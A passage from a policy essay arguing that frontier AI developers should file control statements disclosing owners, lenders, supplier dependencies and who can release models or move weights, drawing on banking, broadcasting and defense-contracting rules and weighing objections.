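Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, but their comparison doesn't mention ownership. The sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act highlights safety frameworks, incident reports and transparency, but not ownership (Office of Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI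 Safety Legislation*, 2026).

All three bills would work better with this information. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, and officials would reasonably want to know who controls the applicant. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, so victims would need to know which company could pay.

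The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require yearly audits and bar a developer from hiring an auditor if either had "a financial interest in the other". Nobody can check for such an interest without knowing who owns both companies. The clause sets no minimum stake, so it might cover an auditor whose pension fund held a few Anthropic shares. Similar questions could arise sooner, because Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

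The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them and could add ownership clauses then.

### How banks, broadcasters and defense contractors do it

Other industries already combine ownership with contracts and debts. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, must approve a company before it takes control of a bank. A company that holds 25% of any class of a bank's voting shares controls it automatically. Below that level, a 2020 rule also looks at how much business the two do together:

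| Investor's share of a voting class | Business with the investor, as a share of the bank's yearly revenue or expenses, that creates a presumption of control |
|---|---|
| 5% to just under 10% | 10% or more |
| 10% to just under 15% | 5% or more |
| 15% to just under 25% | 2% or more |

Suppose a technology company owns 12% of a bank's voting shares and sells it software. The bank has expenses of $500 million a year. If it pays the technology company $20 million of that, or 4%, this test creates no presumption of control. If it pays $30 million, or 6%, the Federal Reserve presumes that the technology company controls the bank, though the company can try to prove otherwise.

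The rule would presume that Microsoft controls OpenAI if Microsoft now holds about 23% and its shares carry ordinary votes. The limit on payments to Microsoft would then be 2% of OpenAI's total costs, and in 2025 they made up about half. Britain's CMA took 15 months to find that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not control. A presumption is much quicker, and it leaves the investor to prove that it lacks control.

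The same table would leave out Amazon's and Google's ties to Anthropic, because it covers an investor's business ties only if the investor holds at least 5% of a class of voting shares. Another part of the rule counts non-voting shares, but only when an investor's total stake reaches a third of the company's equity. A version for AI developers would have to count a supplier's contracts even if the supplier had no votes.

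American broadcasting rules come closer to doing this. The Federal Communications Commission limits how many stations one owner can have in some markets. It can count a company as an owner, even if the company has no votes, when it provides more than 33% of a station's combined equity and debt and supplies more than 15% of its weekly programming. If the rule counted computing instead of programming, Marram's cloud company would easily qualify. Broadcasters file public ownership reports every two years.

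AI governance could use a form that already exists in defense contracting. A company that needs access to classified information must complete Standard Form 328, which has ten questions about foreign interests. They cover foreign holdings of 5% or more of any class of shares, the power to choose directors, and foreign contracts, debts and income. The government doesn't publish the answers. If it finds a risk, it can require the company to limit the foreign owner's role, for example by giving that owner's votes to government-approved American citizens. The form doesn't cover American investors, however powerful.

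### A model control statement

A control statement for AI developers could adapt the defense form to cover domestic investors and the weights of the most capable models. Suppose Marram Labs has also borrowed $600 million from a group of banks. Its statement might contain the following:

| Question | Marram's answer |
|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes directors? | The trust controls three seats and the founders two |
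| Who could change that? | The founders, but only with the trustees' consent |
| Who can release or withdraw a model? | A majority of the board. In an emergency, the chief executive can withdraw a model for 72 hours |
| Whose consent does Marram need? | The cloud company's, before buying computing from its competitors |
| Which suppliers would take more than three months to replace? | The cloud company, which provides 90% of Marram's computing. Replacing it would take 14 months |
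| What can lenders do? | The banks can demand repayment if quarterly revenue falls below a set level, and take Marram's chips if it can't pay |
| Who can copy, move or delete the weights? | Five employees, any two acting together. The cloud company can switch off the machines but has no encryption keys |
| Who receives confidential information? | The cloud company gets weekly revenue figures and a month's notice of new models |
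| What do leaders own in companies that deal with Marram? | One founder owns 12% of a chip designer that Marram pays $80 million a year |

The statement would name the trustees, directors and lenders, and list everyone with at least 5% of the economic interest or the votes. That would include the cloud company, even though it has no votes.

The answer about lenders shows what this adds to a shareholder table. Suppose Marram's quarterly revenue is $230 million and the loan sets the minimum at $200 million. Safety staff want to withdraw a model that brings in $50 million a quarter. Withdrawing it would reduce revenue to

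$230 million − $50 million = $180 million,

and the banks could then demand their $600 million. The trust's directors have the votes to withdraw the model, but doing so might bankrupt the company. A regulator that knew this in advance could ask Marram to negotiate an exception for safety decisions while its revenue was still comfortable.

Marram would file a full version with a regulator and publish a shorter one, which could mention the revenue condition without giving the $200 million figure. It would report changes in who can direct the company, override its board or access the weights within two business days, the same deadline as for Schedule 13D changes. Other changes could wait for an annual update. The regulator would keep every old version so that a court could look up who held which powers on a particular day.

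The statement could have shown readers how much OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing, but it would not reveal the kind of informal pressure that brought Altman back in 2023.

### Objections to wider disclosure

The duty would cost the companies little. If it applied only to large developers as the July bill defines them, each would have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. A statement that cost $2 million a year would add at most 0.6% to that spending over the same period. Most of the information it would require is already in contracts that the companies' lawyers wrote or reviewed. Strauss and colleagues report that companies adapted easily to the SEC's cybersecurity rule, partly because earlier guidance had prepared them.

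Some investors might stay away if they had to be named. Anthropic's suppliers bought shares even though the prospectus named them, so large companies may not mind much. Wealthy individuals and foreign state funds may mind more. Losing a few of them would hurt a struggling startup more than an established developer, which is a good reason to exempt small companies. But a developer should probably hesitate to take money from an investor that would refuse to identify itself even to a regulator.

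Trade secrets need more care. A competitor could use Marram's exact revenue condition to judge how far it must cut prices to push Marram into default. Splitting the statement into public and confidential versions addresses much of this risk, but companies would try to move too much into the confidential one. The SEC faces the same problem with the contracts attached to prospectuses. A regulator could require a reason for each omission and publish older figures once they were harmless.

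Publishing names could also put people in danger. Directors and trustees of the largest developers are mostly public figures already, and the statement would not need to include their home addresses. The risk is greater for the five employees who can move Marram's weights, because a foreign intelligence service could use a list of their names to decide whom to approach. The public needs to know only that there are five such employees and that two must act together. Their names belong in the confidential version, which the regulator would have to protect well.

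Companies would surely redesign their arrangements to avoid reporting. In banking, investors often hold 4.9% or 24.9% of a bank's voting shares to stay just below the limits. An AI investor could do the same with a 5% rule, or replace a written veto with an unwritten understanding that the developer will always consult it first. Questions about an investor's powers are harder to avoid than percentage thresholds, but they are vaguer, and a company's lawyers will prefer the narrowest reading. Using both would help, because a fixed percentage would catch the simple cases and an executive who signed a false answer about the others would risk a penalty.

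Large developers already report to the SEC and merger authorities, and will soon report to New York, so another form could add to the duplication. Moini proposes extending existing reports instead of creating new ones. That works for accounts and large shareholdings but less well for model weights, since no existing corporate report clearly covers who can copy them. A listed developer could refer to its prospectus for facts that are still correct and write new answers only for the rest. A single federal statement that New York also accepted would save more work than any exemption.

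Developers would gain little by moving abroad if the duty to file depended on where they offered their models, as New York's partly does. A developer that moved to London would still have to file in order to serve American customers, and as a private British company it would also have to publish the names of all its shareholders. The rule could not cover a developer that gave up the American market. Few would do so to keep a loan agreement private, but a developer backed by a hostile government might, and security agencies most want to know about developers of that kind.

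Knowing who controls a developer may not change how it behaves. Publicity alone has a mixed record. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the companies knew that researchers would publish the results. Changes to the indicators explain some of the drop, but Wan and colleagues also found that companies had stopped disclosing some information they used to publish.

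Mandatory disclosure has better evidence behind it. In 1964 Congress added section 12(g), which forced many companies whose shares traded outside the stock exchanges to publish accounts for the first time. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (2006), by the economists Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen, found that between the law's proposal and its start, shares in the most affected companies rose by 11.5% to 22.1% more than those of similar companies that already had to report. The economists concluded that disclosure had probably made managers focus more on shareholders' returns.

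Disclosure is not clearly good for an AI developer with a public mission, because if only investors can act on it, they may press the developer to release models sooner. The effect on safety depends on giving the same facts to someone with different interests and the power to act on them, such as a licensing office that could withhold approval of Marram's next model until the banks changed their loan terms.
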